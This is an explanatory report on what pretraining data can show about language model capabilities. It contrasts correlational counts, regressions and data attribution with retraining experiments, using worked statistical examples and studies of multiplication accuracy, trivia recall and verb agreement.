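# What training data explains about language model capabilities: correlation, data attribution and experiment

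## What it means to say that training data explains a capability

A language model is a computer program that learns to assign probabilities to pieces of text by processing an enormous amount of writing. When a model is good at arithmetic or bad at recalling obscure facts, researchers often look for the reason in that writing. They count how many times a number or a name occurs, measure how much of the text is computer code, or search for the documents that mattered most. In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reported that dialogue-rich, interpersonal writing had an outsized influence on a model's social reasoning. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its models with their training data.) Such a statement can mean several things, and a study that supports one meaning may leave the others untested.

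### Pretraining, checkpoints and test scores

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. Developers assemble a large body of text, called a pretraining corpus, and software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies by Chang and Bergen (2024), gives the example of "preposterous", which might be split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous".

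The model then predicts each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. After "The dog", for example, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Each step usually covers between 100,000 and 4 million tokens, and a full run takes 100,000 to a million steps. Whatever the model can do with numbers after pretraining, it learned from predicting text that contains numbers, since nobody programs in a rule for multiplication.

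Corpora have grown very large. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two Ai2 models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. Post-training came next, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests. Much of the research on what a corpus explains uses the base model, the version before post-training.

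The corpus is only one of the things that shape a model. Another is the architecture, the design of the network. Most current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which mixes information from different positions in the text. LSTMs (an older design) and state-space models instead read the text in order and carry forward a running summary of it. A developer can train two architectures on one corpus, or one architecture on two corpora, and what a study can show about the effect of the corpus depends on which of these it did.

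Chance also affects what a model learns. Its parameters start as random numbers, and the training documents are usually shuffled. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a researcher can repeat a run or vary it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that even broad findings can depend on the seed, and that a behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data. A researcher who studies a single run cannot tell how much of the result comes from the corpus and how much from chance.

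During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models of between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, eight trained on each of two versions of the same public corpus, with 154 checkpoints for each model. Because the team also published the order of the data, a researcher can take a checkpoint from the middle of training and count how often a word had occurred in the text up to that point. The original release had only one seed per model; the team estimated that 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. Researchers call a set of models with shared data, code and design choices a model family. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a newer family of five models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers with modest computing resources. *What do Language Models Learn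 and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints per model across several families to see in what order abilities appear.

A capability is a kind of task that a model can do, such as translating or multiplying. In practice, researchers measure it by the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. This score is a proxy, and sometimes a poor one. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a benchmark samples one facet of a capability and does not define it. Small models may also do no better than guessing on hard tests. A score near chance may mean that the model lacks the ability entirely, or only that the test was too hard to detect a partial ability. Differences between these small models are also lost in the noise, a problem that Ettinger and colleagues deal with by averaging over clusters of tasks that test similar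 abilities.

The other side of the comparison is a corpus feature. This is any measurable property of the training text, such as the number of times "24" occurs in it or the share of documents that are code.

### Three claims about one multiplication test

For example, Biderman and colleagues gave the Pythia models 5,000 multiplication questions, pairing each first number from 0 to 99 with each second number from 1 to 50. They averaged the accuracy for each first number and compared this average with the number of times that number occurred in the text the checkpoint had been trained on. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 12-billion-parameter model was more accurate on the most frequent tenth of the first numbers than on the least frequent tenth, by 13.2 percentage points early in training (step 13,000) and by 75.6 at the end (step 143,000).

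Saying that the training data explains how well this model multiplies may mean only that the model is more accurate on the test numbers that occur more often in the corpus. The accuracy gap directly supports that correlation for this model and these questions.

The conclusion may also be a forecast. For example, a researcher could leave the number 83 out of the analysis, count its occurrences in the corpus, and predict the model's accuracy before testing the model on it. Biderman and colleagues similarly suggest counting how often a piece of information occurs in the training data to predict whether a model of a given size will be able to recall it. Researchers can check such forecasts by fitting the relation between frequency and accuracy on some items and comparing its predictions with the results on the rest. A feature that passes this test has predictive power, but only for cases drawn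 like those already seen. Accurate forecasts for two-digit numerals give little assurance about six-digit numerals or numbers spelled out in words.

The remaining possibility is a claim about what would happen if the training data changed: if developers added many more occurrences of 83 to the corpus and retrained the model, it would multiply 83 more accurately, and if they removed occurrences, it would do worse. In this report, an account has explanatory power to the extent that it correctly predicts the effects of such changes. The multiplication test cannot establish that changing the counts would change accuracy. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in ordinary text and also easy to multiply by, so ease could produce some of the accuracy gap whatever the counts were. Ease would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both frequency and accuracy. The added occurrences of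 83 might also all be in dates and prices, which contain no multiplication to learn from.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, put the difference into symbols. Let M be a trained model's performance, D its training corpus and P a property of corpora, such as containing a certain symbol exactly N times. Then

E[M | D ∈ P]

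is the average performance among models whose corpora happen to have the property, while

E[M | do(D ∈ P)]

is the average when the researcher imposes the property and leaves the process behind the data otherwise as it was. A correlation estimates the first quantity. A developer who plans to edit a corpus needs the second, and nothing guarantees that the two agree.

Biderman and colleagues tested whether changing the training data would change a model's gender bias, though they ran no such test for arithmetic. They went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training on otherwise identical data. The bias they measured went down.

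"Changing the data" is itself ambiguous. Matlin and colleagues separate three operations, writing f for a score and θ for the trained parameters:

- Removing a document z and training without it changes the score by f(θ₋z) − f(θ), a difference to consider over many random draws of the training run.
- Reweighting z means counting it slightly more or less. If its weight is 1 + ε, the quantity of interest is the slope of f with respect to ε at ε = 0.
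- Replacing one mixture of sources w with another, w′, changes the score by f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w).

The estimated effect of one change to the training data does not apply to another. Deleting a single page of times tables from a corpus of trillions of tokens would probably make no measurable difference to a model's arithmetic. Replacing a tenth of the corpus with arithmetic exercises might make a large difference, but it would also remove other text. The effect also depends on the stage of training, since text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it.

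Even a successful change to the training data leaves part of the cause unexplained. Suppose the extra arithmetic text does raise the multiplication score. The cause might be the frequency of the numbers or the worked steps that came with them, and the higher score alone is consistent with both. Biderman and colleagues rank predicting, redirecting and designing a training run as progressively harder, but count all three as signs of understanding rather than understanding itself, because one can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it, or find a good recipe by trying enough of them.

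Matlin, who worked on the study of social reasoning, treats which data contributed and whether changing the data would help as separate questions that need separate evidence. The word "influence" in the report about social reasoning, however, most naturally implies that less dialogue in the corpus would have meant weaker social reasoning.

### Words, questions, documents and models

Studies also differ in what they count as one observation. It may be a single word in its context. For example, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) relates the log-probability a model assigns to a word (the logarithm of its probability) to the word's n-gram probability, which is the probability of the word given the n − 1 words before it, estimated by counting sequences in a corpus. An observation may also be a test question, or a training document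 with a score for its contribution. It can also be a whole model, reduced to one row in a table that gives its size, the make-up of its corpus and its average score.

A finding about one of these units may not hold for another, partly because averages can hide differences between individual responses. Chang and Bergen observe that performance on broad benchmarks is fairly consistent for models of a given size and architecture, but responses to particular inputs are not. A corpus feature could therefore predict a model's average score quite closely without helping to identify which questions the model will get wrong.

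A correlation within one model also doesn't establish a correlation across models. The largest Pythia model multiplies frequent numbers more accurately than rare ones, but a model trained on more numbers won't necessarily multiply better than one trained on fewer, because the corpus with more numbers may consist of price lists. The pattern also need not recur within every model. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with the same four examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers was only 8.6 points at the end of training. Small models get few of these products right at any frequency, so their accuracy can't vary much with frequency.

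The effects of individual documents do not simply add up either. If two pages state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, because the other still carries the fact, while removing both may erase it from what the model learns. Each page would then score about zero even though the pair has a large effect. Matlin and colleagues note that the sum of document scores is not the effect of the group, and that broad categories can conceal effects in opposite directions. They recommend that developers match the unit of attribution to the unit of intervention, so a developer who is thinking of dropping an entire website needs evidence at the level of websites.

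### Removing an ability, or adding one

In safety work, the claim about change usually matters most. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies, so they would like some dangerous abilities never to form. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of prevention from restricting access to an existing ability and from removing the ability after pretraining. Data filtering, which removes selected text from the corpus before training, prevents an ability only if the ability depends on that text. Otherwise, the model could still develop the ability from the remaining text. For example, a model trained without papers on dangerous viruses still learns from textbooks on ordinary ones.

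*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing documents flagged for knowledge related to biological threats yields a model that durably lacks that knowledge. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens; where filtering had shortened the corpus, the team repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total. Developers who add text also assume that changing the training data changes what a model can do. Olmo 3's developers included extra mathematics and code in its later training stages because they expected this to raise mathematics and coding scores.

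The question also matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Most of this work describes how a finished model arrives at an output. Biderman and colleagues argue that the more scientific question is why the model developed the behaviour, and any answer has to refer to training.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, the strongest evidence would come from changing the training data in controlled experiments, but researchers seldom do this at realistic scale because it costs so much. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days to pretrain on up to 1,024 graphics processors. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole run, including post-training, cost $2.75 million. Each altered version of the corpus would need another pretraining run, as would each additional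 random seed.

Researchers have therefore turned to a range of methods, most of which require less computation. The simplest studies take one model and correlate how often a word, number or fact occurs in its corpus with how well the model answers questions about that item. Regressions on word predictions combine several corpus features and measure the share of variation in a model's log-probabilities that these features account for, known as R². Other regressions treat each released model as one data point and relate its benchmark scores to its size and the composition of its corpus. Data attribution assigns scores to individual training documents, often using influence functions, which estimate from gradients how an output would respond to a small change in one document's weight. In retraining experiments, researchers alter the corpus, train again with other conditions held fixed, and compare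 the resulting models. Architecture comparisons check whether a relation between data and behaviour appears in each of several network designs.

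## Why a feature can predict behaviour without explaining it

Nearly all of these methods rely at some point on a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. A researcher who regresses accuracy on word frequency picks the line that makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible. R², the share of variance explained, compares those errors with the errors from guessing the average every time:

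R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 means that the feature predicts exactly, and an R² of 0 means that it predicts no better than the guess. "Explained" is a technical term here and does not imply causation. A thermometer's reading accounts for nearly all the variance in a room's temperature, but warming the thermometer by hand does not heat the room.

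### A feature with no effect and an R² of 0.52

The gap between predicting and explaining is easiest to see when the true causes are known, so consider an invented version of the Pythia multiplication test. Each item is a number by which the model has to multiply. F is the number's frequency in the corpus, D is how difficult it is to multiply by, and Y is the model's accuracy on it. All three are on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. As round numbers are both common and easy, F and D have a correlation of −0.8. Accuracy depends on difficulty alone:

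Y = −0.9D + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.19

F does not appear in this equation. Difficulty is a confounder, since it affects both F and Y.

Suppose a researcher has only F and Y, and regresses Y on F. The slope is the covariance of F and Y (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the variance of F. The covariance is (−0.9) × (−0.8) = 0.72 and the variance of F is 1, so the slope is 0.72. With a single predictor, R² is the squared correlation, 0.72² ≈ 0.52. Frequency therefore accounts for about half the variance in accuracy, even though it has no effect on accuracy.

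Testing the line on new items doesn't expose the problem. Suppose the researcher fits the line to half the items and uses it to predict accuracy on the other half. The same process produced both halves, so the easy numbers are again the common ones and R² is again about 0.52. The forecasts are good. For a number with F = 1, the best guess for Y is indeed 0.72.

Suppose a developer acts on the regression and adds text containing the numbers with F = 1, doubling their F to 2. The line predicts that accuracy will rise from 0.72 to 1.44, but it stays at 0.72 because the numbers are just as hard to multiply by as before. In the notation of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, E[Y | F = 2] is 1.44, while E[Y | do(F = 2)], the average if the developer set every number's frequency to 2, is 0.

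A higher R² would not show that F has an effect. With less noise and a tighter link between frequency and difficulty, R² could reach the 98% found in some regressions on word predictions, and the effect of F would still be zero.

### Overfitting is a different problem

Held-out data protect against another mistake, called overfitting. A formula fitted to a small sample adapts partly to chance patterns in that sample, so its R² there is too high. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, give an example with 50 observations and 20 weak predictors, where the true R² is 0.07. The fitted formulas average 0.45 on the sample used to fit them and 0.02 on new data. Yarkoni and Westfall add that the researcher must apply the exact fitted formula to the new data, because refitting its coefficients there could overfit again.

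The example with F and D has one predictor and can have any number of items, so overfitting plays no part. Its R² is accurate. The error arises only when someone treats the slope as an effect, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers in many fields confuse explaining with predicting, partly because statisticians have not distinguished the two clearly. In Shmueli's definition of explanatory modelling, a researcher starts with a causal theory and uses data to test it. In predictive modelling, the researcher wants accurate forecasts of new cases and does not need to know why they are accurate. Shmueli conjectures that social scientists nearly always test causal theories with regressions on observational data. Those regressions measure association, and the researchers rely on the theory for the causal interpretation.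 Shmueli uses "explanatory power" to mean the strength of the fitted relationship, usually reported as R², so a regression can have high explanatory power and still be useless for predicting what a change to the data would do.

The two aims can favour different formulas even when the data are the same. Shmueli divides the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

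Noise is the part of the outcome that no formula could predict, which is 0.19 in the example. Bias is the systematic error from using the wrong formula. Estimation variance comes from estimating the coefficients from a limited sample. Someone who wants to know the causes tries to eliminate bias, while someone who wants good forecasts minimises the total and will accept some bias if it reduces variance by more.

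Leaving out a real cause can therefore improve the forecasts. Change the example slightly, so that frequency does have a small effect of 0.05 on accuracy. According to a rule that Shmueli takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley, omitting a cause helps when the noise variance exceeds the squared effect, times the number of observations n, times the part of the cause's variance that it does not share with the other predictors. Difficulty accounts for 0.64 of the variance in F and leaves 0.36, so the condition is

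0.19 > 0.05² × n × 0.36

which holds for n up to 211. With 200 questions, a researcher who drops frequency will on average predict slightly better, and would be wrong to conclude that frequency has no effect.

Large datasets contain redundant causes too. Shmueli recounts how one of the leading teams in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, tried adding information such as actors and directors. The team was sure that these affect what people like, but adding them did not improve the accuracy of a well-tuned system that already used viewers' past ratings.

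### The case for prediction

Yarkoni and Westfall accept this argument but want researchers to pay more attention to prediction. They think psychologists have produced many intricate causal theories with little or no known ability to forecast behaviour. A theory that captures something important should usually survive a test on new data, so failing one counts against it. They also note that very different kinds of model often predict equally well, which should make researchers less confident in their interpretation of any one model. But they still regard randomised experiments as the gold standard for conclusions about causes. In *Explanation, Prediction, And Causality*, Watts, Beck and colleagues likewise argue that social scientists should care about predictive accuracy even if they have no interest in forecasting itself.

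The ecology paper *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference* (2025) defends predictive models within the hypothetico-deductive tradition, in which a scientist derives a prediction from a causal hypothesis and checks it against observations. This can work well if the rival hypotheses make different predictions. In the example, however, "frequency raises accuracy" and "easy numbers are common" both imply a slope of 0.72 for items from this corpus, so testing more of these items can't distinguish between them.

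Testing a feature on items from a different source might help show whether it explains behaviour or only predicts it. Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, classify research by how far it estimates causal effects and how seriously it tests predictions, and they want more work that does both. In its summary of the paper, Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, mentions cross-domain testing as one way to do this.

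Suppose a second model learns from stock lists, where a number's frequency is unrelated to its difficulty, and difficulty affects the model's accuracy exactly as before. The researcher applies the old line, Y = 0.72F, without refitting it. The squared error now averages 1.52, compared with 1 for guessing the average, so R² is −0.52. If frequency had been the cause and had worked the same way in both models, the line would still have fit. The test can show this because the new corpus removes the correlation between frequency and ease. Text from another ordinary website would probably preserve that correlation, and the line would then predict accuracy even though frequency doesn't cause it.

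Predictive accuracy can also be a fair guide to explanation under some conditions. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022), based on large simulations of Bayesian regressions, endorses it for choosing among models that are causally consistent, meaning that they respect the true pattern of causes. This condition is hard to meet in corpus studies, because the researcher is usually still trying to find that pattern.

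### Confounders, mediators and collinearity

The usual way to control for a confounder is to add it to the regression. The coefficient on frequency then measures how the outcome varies with frequency among numbers of equal difficulty. If D is measured perfectly, the coefficient on F correctly drops to 0, the coefficient on D is −0.9, and R² rises to 0.81.

But the researcher has to know that difficulty is a confounder. Suppose instead that frequency reduces difficulty. This could happen because many tokenizers keep common strings of digits whole but split rare ones, and split numbers may be harder to multiply. Frequency then affects accuracy through difficulty, which makes difficulty a mediator. The equation for difficulty becomes D = −0.8F + noise with a variance of 0.36, and the equation for Y is unchanged.

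Every variance and correlation is the same as before, so the regressions are too. The coefficient on F is still 0.72 alone and 0 after controlling for D. But raising F by one unit now raises accuracy by 0.72, and the 0 means only that frequency has no effect on accuracy except through difficulty. A researcher who took the 0 to mean "no effect" would be wrong and could not discover the mistake from the data. *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) makes the general point that models with equal predictive accuracy stop being equivalent once we use them to predict what an intervention would do.

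Controlling for every available variable doesn't solve the problem either. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* (2020) warns that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the effect of interest may introduce bias instead of removing it. Suppose that a model is more confident when a number is common and also when the multiplication is easy. Confidence is then a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Controlling for confidence means comparing answers with the same confidence, and among these, the ones about rare numbers will tend to be the easy ones, so rarity will look more helpful than it is.

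Collinearity, a strong correlation between predictors, is a separate problem. When two features move together, few cases help to estimate the effect of either one alone. Only 36% of the variance in F is independent of D, so the standard error of F's coefficient (roughly, how much the estimate varies from sample to sample) is 1/√0.36 ≈ 1.7 times what it would be without the correlation. If the correlation were −0.95, the factor would be 3.2. Shmueli notes that collinearity matters for interpreting individual coefficients but hardly matters for forecasting. More data would reduce the standard error, though they would not remove confounding, and a regression across 92 released models may have too little data.

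### Controlling for a noisy measure

Nobody observes difficulty directly. A researcher would have to use a stand-in, such as the number of digits to carry or people's ratings, and any stand-in contains some error. Let D* be D plus random error with a variance of 1. Half the variance of D* is then true difficulty, so its reliability is 0.5. Regressing accuracy on F and D* gives

Y ≈ 0.53F − 0.24D*

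with an R² of 0.60. The researcher has controlled for difficulty, in the usual phrase, and frequency still has a large coefficient.

This happens because holding D* fixed does not hold D fixed. Take two numbers with the same D*, one common and one rare. Common numbers tend to be easy, so the common one is probably the easier of the two, and the error in D* has hidden this. Frequency supplies the missing information about difficulty and gets a positive coefficient for it. If the error has variance v, the coefficient on F is

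0.72v / (0.36 + v)

| Error variance in D* | Reliability of D* | Coefficient on F (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| No control at all | – | 0.72 |

Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8, which here leaves more than 40% of the spurious slope in place.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two have a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, reduces it only to 0.33, which is still statistically significant. In 92% of 10,000 simulations,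 the spurious correlation remained significant after controlling for heat ratings.

Larger samples make false positives more likely, because they make the estimate more precise without moving it towards the truth. A significance test at the usual threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with correlations of only 0.2 and a sample of 30,000, the rate is 25% when the reliability is 0.8 and 76% when it is 0.4. In the example, the coefficient of 0.53 is about 7 standard errors from zero with 100 items and about 69 with 10,000. Corpus studies can easily have samples of that size, so a tiny p-value after controlling for a rough measure of difficulty is weak evidence of an effect.

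Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which represent the measurement error explicitly. A researcher who knew that the error in D* had a variance of 1 could subtract 1 from the variance of D*, and the coefficient on F would fall to 0. When the reliability is uncertain, as it usually is, the researcher can still calculate how unreliable the control would have to be to account for the whole coefficient, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. Few papers that mention a control do this, and *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) cautions that authors sometimes write that they controlled for a variable when they did not.

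### Shares of variance and Shapley values

After fitting a regression, researchers often divide its R² among the features to see which matters most. One method is to drop a feature, refit, and record how far R² falls. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Beyond Decodability* to study the internal activations of text and speech models, where a word's identity and grammatical category are highly correlated. They acknowledge that the method is observational and cannot establish causal structure.

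In the regression on F and D*, dropping frequency lowers R² by 0.19, and dropping measured difficulty lowers it by 0.08. By this measure, frequency, which has no effect, matters more than twice as much as difficulty, the only real cause. Either feature can predict the other 0.33 of the variance, and the regression doesn't show which one is responsible for it.

Del Giudice (2024) points out in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that some variables may contribute more to prediction than others merely because they are measured with less error. This is a particular hazard for research on training data. A program can count a word's occurrences exactly, but other possible explanations, such as difficulty or document quality, usually need rough proxies, so frequency can predict better because it is measured without error.

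Shapley values, from game theory, also divide the shared part. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each raises R² when it enters. Frequency adds 0.52 if it enters first and 0.19 if it enters after D*, so its share is 0.35. Measured difficulty adds 0.41 or 0.08, for a share of 0.24. The shares add up to the total R², apart from rounding, but frequency still has the larger share. Even with a perfect measure of difficulty, when the coefficient on F is exactly 0, frequency would keep a share of 0.26, because it predicts accuracy well when it enters first.

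Software more often applies Shapley values to individual predictions. For a linear formula, the common calculation multiplies each feature's coefficient by its distance from the average. A number with F = 2 would get 0.53 × 2 = 1.06 from its frequency. This correctly describes the fitted formula, whose output rises by 0.53 when F rises by one, but it doesn't show how the language model would change if text were added to its corpus. Del Giudice makes a similar point about tools for interpreting complex predictors, which typically explain how the predictor reaches its output and not the phenomenon itself. Two predictors that forecast equally well can also suggest conflicting explanations.

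*The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects* (Stratton and Thor, 2026) proposes a causal R², which measures how much an outcome's variance would fall if a feature's average causal effect were eliminated. Estimating it requires experimental data as well as observational data. In one application, class size predicts 8% of the variation in reading scores but explains only 3%. In the frequency example, the ordinary R² is 0.52 and the causal R² is 0.

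Even the share of variation that a cause explains depends on the population studied and doesn't measure the strength of the cause in general. Stratton and Thor find that sodium raises blood pressure by similar amounts in men and women but explains far less of the variation among women. Similarly, if every corpus in a study were exactly 10% code, the proportion of code would account for none of the differences between the models, even though removing the code might ruin their ability to program.

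### Five claims and the evidence for them

Matlin and colleagues divide the claims that people make about training data into five, each with its own standard of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Certain data contributed to a behaviour | An attribution estimate for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | That the same data would be useful in later training |
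| A certain property might explain the contribution | Inspection of the content, wording and structure of the data, including rival explanations | That the model really depends on this property |
| The relation predicts unseen outcomes | Predictions checked on evidence that played no part in constructing them | That a forecast of attribution scores also predicts the effect of changing the data |
| A change to the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and measures its side effects | That the reason for making the change was right, or that it would work elsewhere |
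| The data shape the model's computation in a certain way | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data would be best for future training |

The regression of accuracy on F has a held-out R² of 0.52, which supports only the claim about unseen outcomes. Retraining with added text that contains certain numbers would test whether the addition helps.

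Developers can discover that a change to the training data works long before they understand why. A plausible description of high-scoring documents doesn't establish what made them useful. Matlin and colleagues call such a description a hypothesis, because a text's organisation, its source website and the words it shares with the test questions could each produce the same score.

Matlin and colleagues apply the scheme to work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence scores to make small models less toxic. Deleting the top-scoring tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. High scores had gone to toxic passages, but also to common function words and to odd tokens in harmless text. Suppressing selected tokens during pretraining, instead of deleting whole documents, cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues count this as evidence that suppressing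 the tokens helps. But the tests on larger models reused the same slice of web text, so it is still unknown whether the property that Coalson and colleagues identified would pick out the right tokens in a different corpus.

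## Correlations between how often something appears in the corpus and how well a model answers

The easiest way to look for an effect of the corpus is to count how often the items in a set of test questions appear in it and check whether accuracy rises with the count. This requires a public corpus but no further training. Accuracy usually rises, often steeply. The studies differ mainly in which other explanations they can rule out, and only some of the researchers also changed the counts experimentally.

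### Common numbers and well-documented facts

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave 5,000 multiplication and 5,000 addition problems to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of English text, so the team could count how often each number appeared in it. The numbers in the problems came from much the same ranges as in the later Pythia test, and the team likewise compared problems whose first number was among the most common tenth with those whose first number was among the rarest tenth.

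With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It got 88.2% of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the rarest of these numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would handle 23 about as well as 24, so evaluators should look at a model's training data before crediting it with reasoning. They add that they are not making a causal claim and may have missed some confounders.

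*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared how accurately models answer trivia questions with how many documents in the corpus mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. The researchers found them with an entity linker, a program that recognises that "Dante" and "Alighieri" are the same person, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

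Some documents that mention Dante and Florence don't give his birthplace. When the team read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count is therefore a rough measure of how often the corpus states a fact.

### Common items may also be easier

Razeghi and colleagues averaged accuracy for each first number over the same range of second numbers, so the gap cannot be explained by common first numbers being paired with easier second numbers. But round numbers are easy to multiply by any number, and the team did not measure this.

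They also ranked the questions by how often the first number occurs within five words of the correct answer, and the gap for multiplication grew to 89.9 points. This count is closer to the question, but ranking by it no longer balances the second numbers between frequent and rare questions. For example, 10 and 20 often occur together, so 10 times 2 ranks high, but it is also an easy question.

In one task, converting decades into years, GPT-J's gap fell from 38.8 points with two examples in the prompt to zero with eight. The model may have learned to append a zero to any number, common or rare. However, its accuracy with eight examples was 99.6%, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

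Kandpal and colleagues tested the objection that questions about obscure facts are simply harder. They used questions that five people had each answered with the relevant text in front of them, and scored one person's answers against the other four's. Unlike the models, people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the corpus. This comparison is weak evidence because the people could read the answer while the models had to recall it. In a more convincing test, the prompt included the paragraph with the answer, and the models' accuracy also fell as the number of documents rose. Questions about obscure facts are therefore no harder for the models to understand, and the difficulty must lie in recall. Some facts could still be harder to memorise for reasons other than their frequency, such as an unusual name that the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

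### Counts that stand in for other counts

Facts about famous people appear often, and so do their names. Accuracy therefore also rises with the number of documents that mention Dante and with the number that mention Florence. To find out which count mattered, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose two entities occur together in fewer than five documents. Among these questions, neither single count correlated with accuracy. They concluded that the single counts had predicted accuracy only because common entities occur together more often. Models do poorly on questions in this group, so there was less variation in accuracy to predict, but the result is what one would expect if models learn facts from the documents that state them.

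The joint count could also be a stand-in for variety. A fact that appears in 10,000 documents probably appears in encyclopaedias, travel guides, school essays and quizzes, in many different wordings. One that appears in ten documents may have a single wording that other sites have copied. Kandpal and colleagues did not measure variety separately from repetition, so either could explain the better recall.

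Counts from different corpora are also nearly interchangeable. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by their document counts in five corpora, and the correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A researcher could therefore predict BLOOM's accuracy from a corpus that BLOOM never trained on. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data, so they estimated its counts by scaling up those from OpenWebText, a smaller public corpus, and accuracy rose with these counts as well. This is useful for forecasting, but it means that the correlation reflects how much people write about a subject in general, and can't show the effect of the text in one particular corpus.

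### Deleting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained two 4.8-billion-parameter models, the first on all of C4, a public collection of web pages. For the second, they sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both entities, about 30% of the corpus. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few documents, but the second did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many.

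The questions were the same for both models, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. To account for this, the team looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training affected those questions too. Comparing them with questions about equally well-documented facts whose documents stayed in the corpus would have separated the effect of deleting documents from the effect of shorter training.

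The deletions also reduced every count to zero, so they show that a model needs some of these documents, but not how much accuracy it would lose if their number fell from 10,000 to 1,000. Deleting a page also removed any other information it contained about Dante, Florence or Italy.

### Setting the frequencies of 60 verbs

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) had more control over the counts in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They studied how BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in blanks, handles the English rule that a verb agrees with its subject. Given "The section ___ nothing", the model is right if it scores "adds" higher than "add".

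The team trained BERT on Wikipedia so that they could count every word it had seen. They built nonsense sentences, such as "The cities of chaperones play a long history", so that only the subject revealed the right verb form. The error rate was 15.6% when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6% when they never had. A model that had only memorised pairs of words would have had to guess on pairs it had never seen, and would have been wrong half the time.

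Frequency still predicted the errors. BERT made fewer mistakes when the correct form was common, and when it was more common than the incorrect form. "Combat", for example, is both a noun and a plural verb, and occurs 102 times as often as "combats". The error rate on nonsense sentences was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one.

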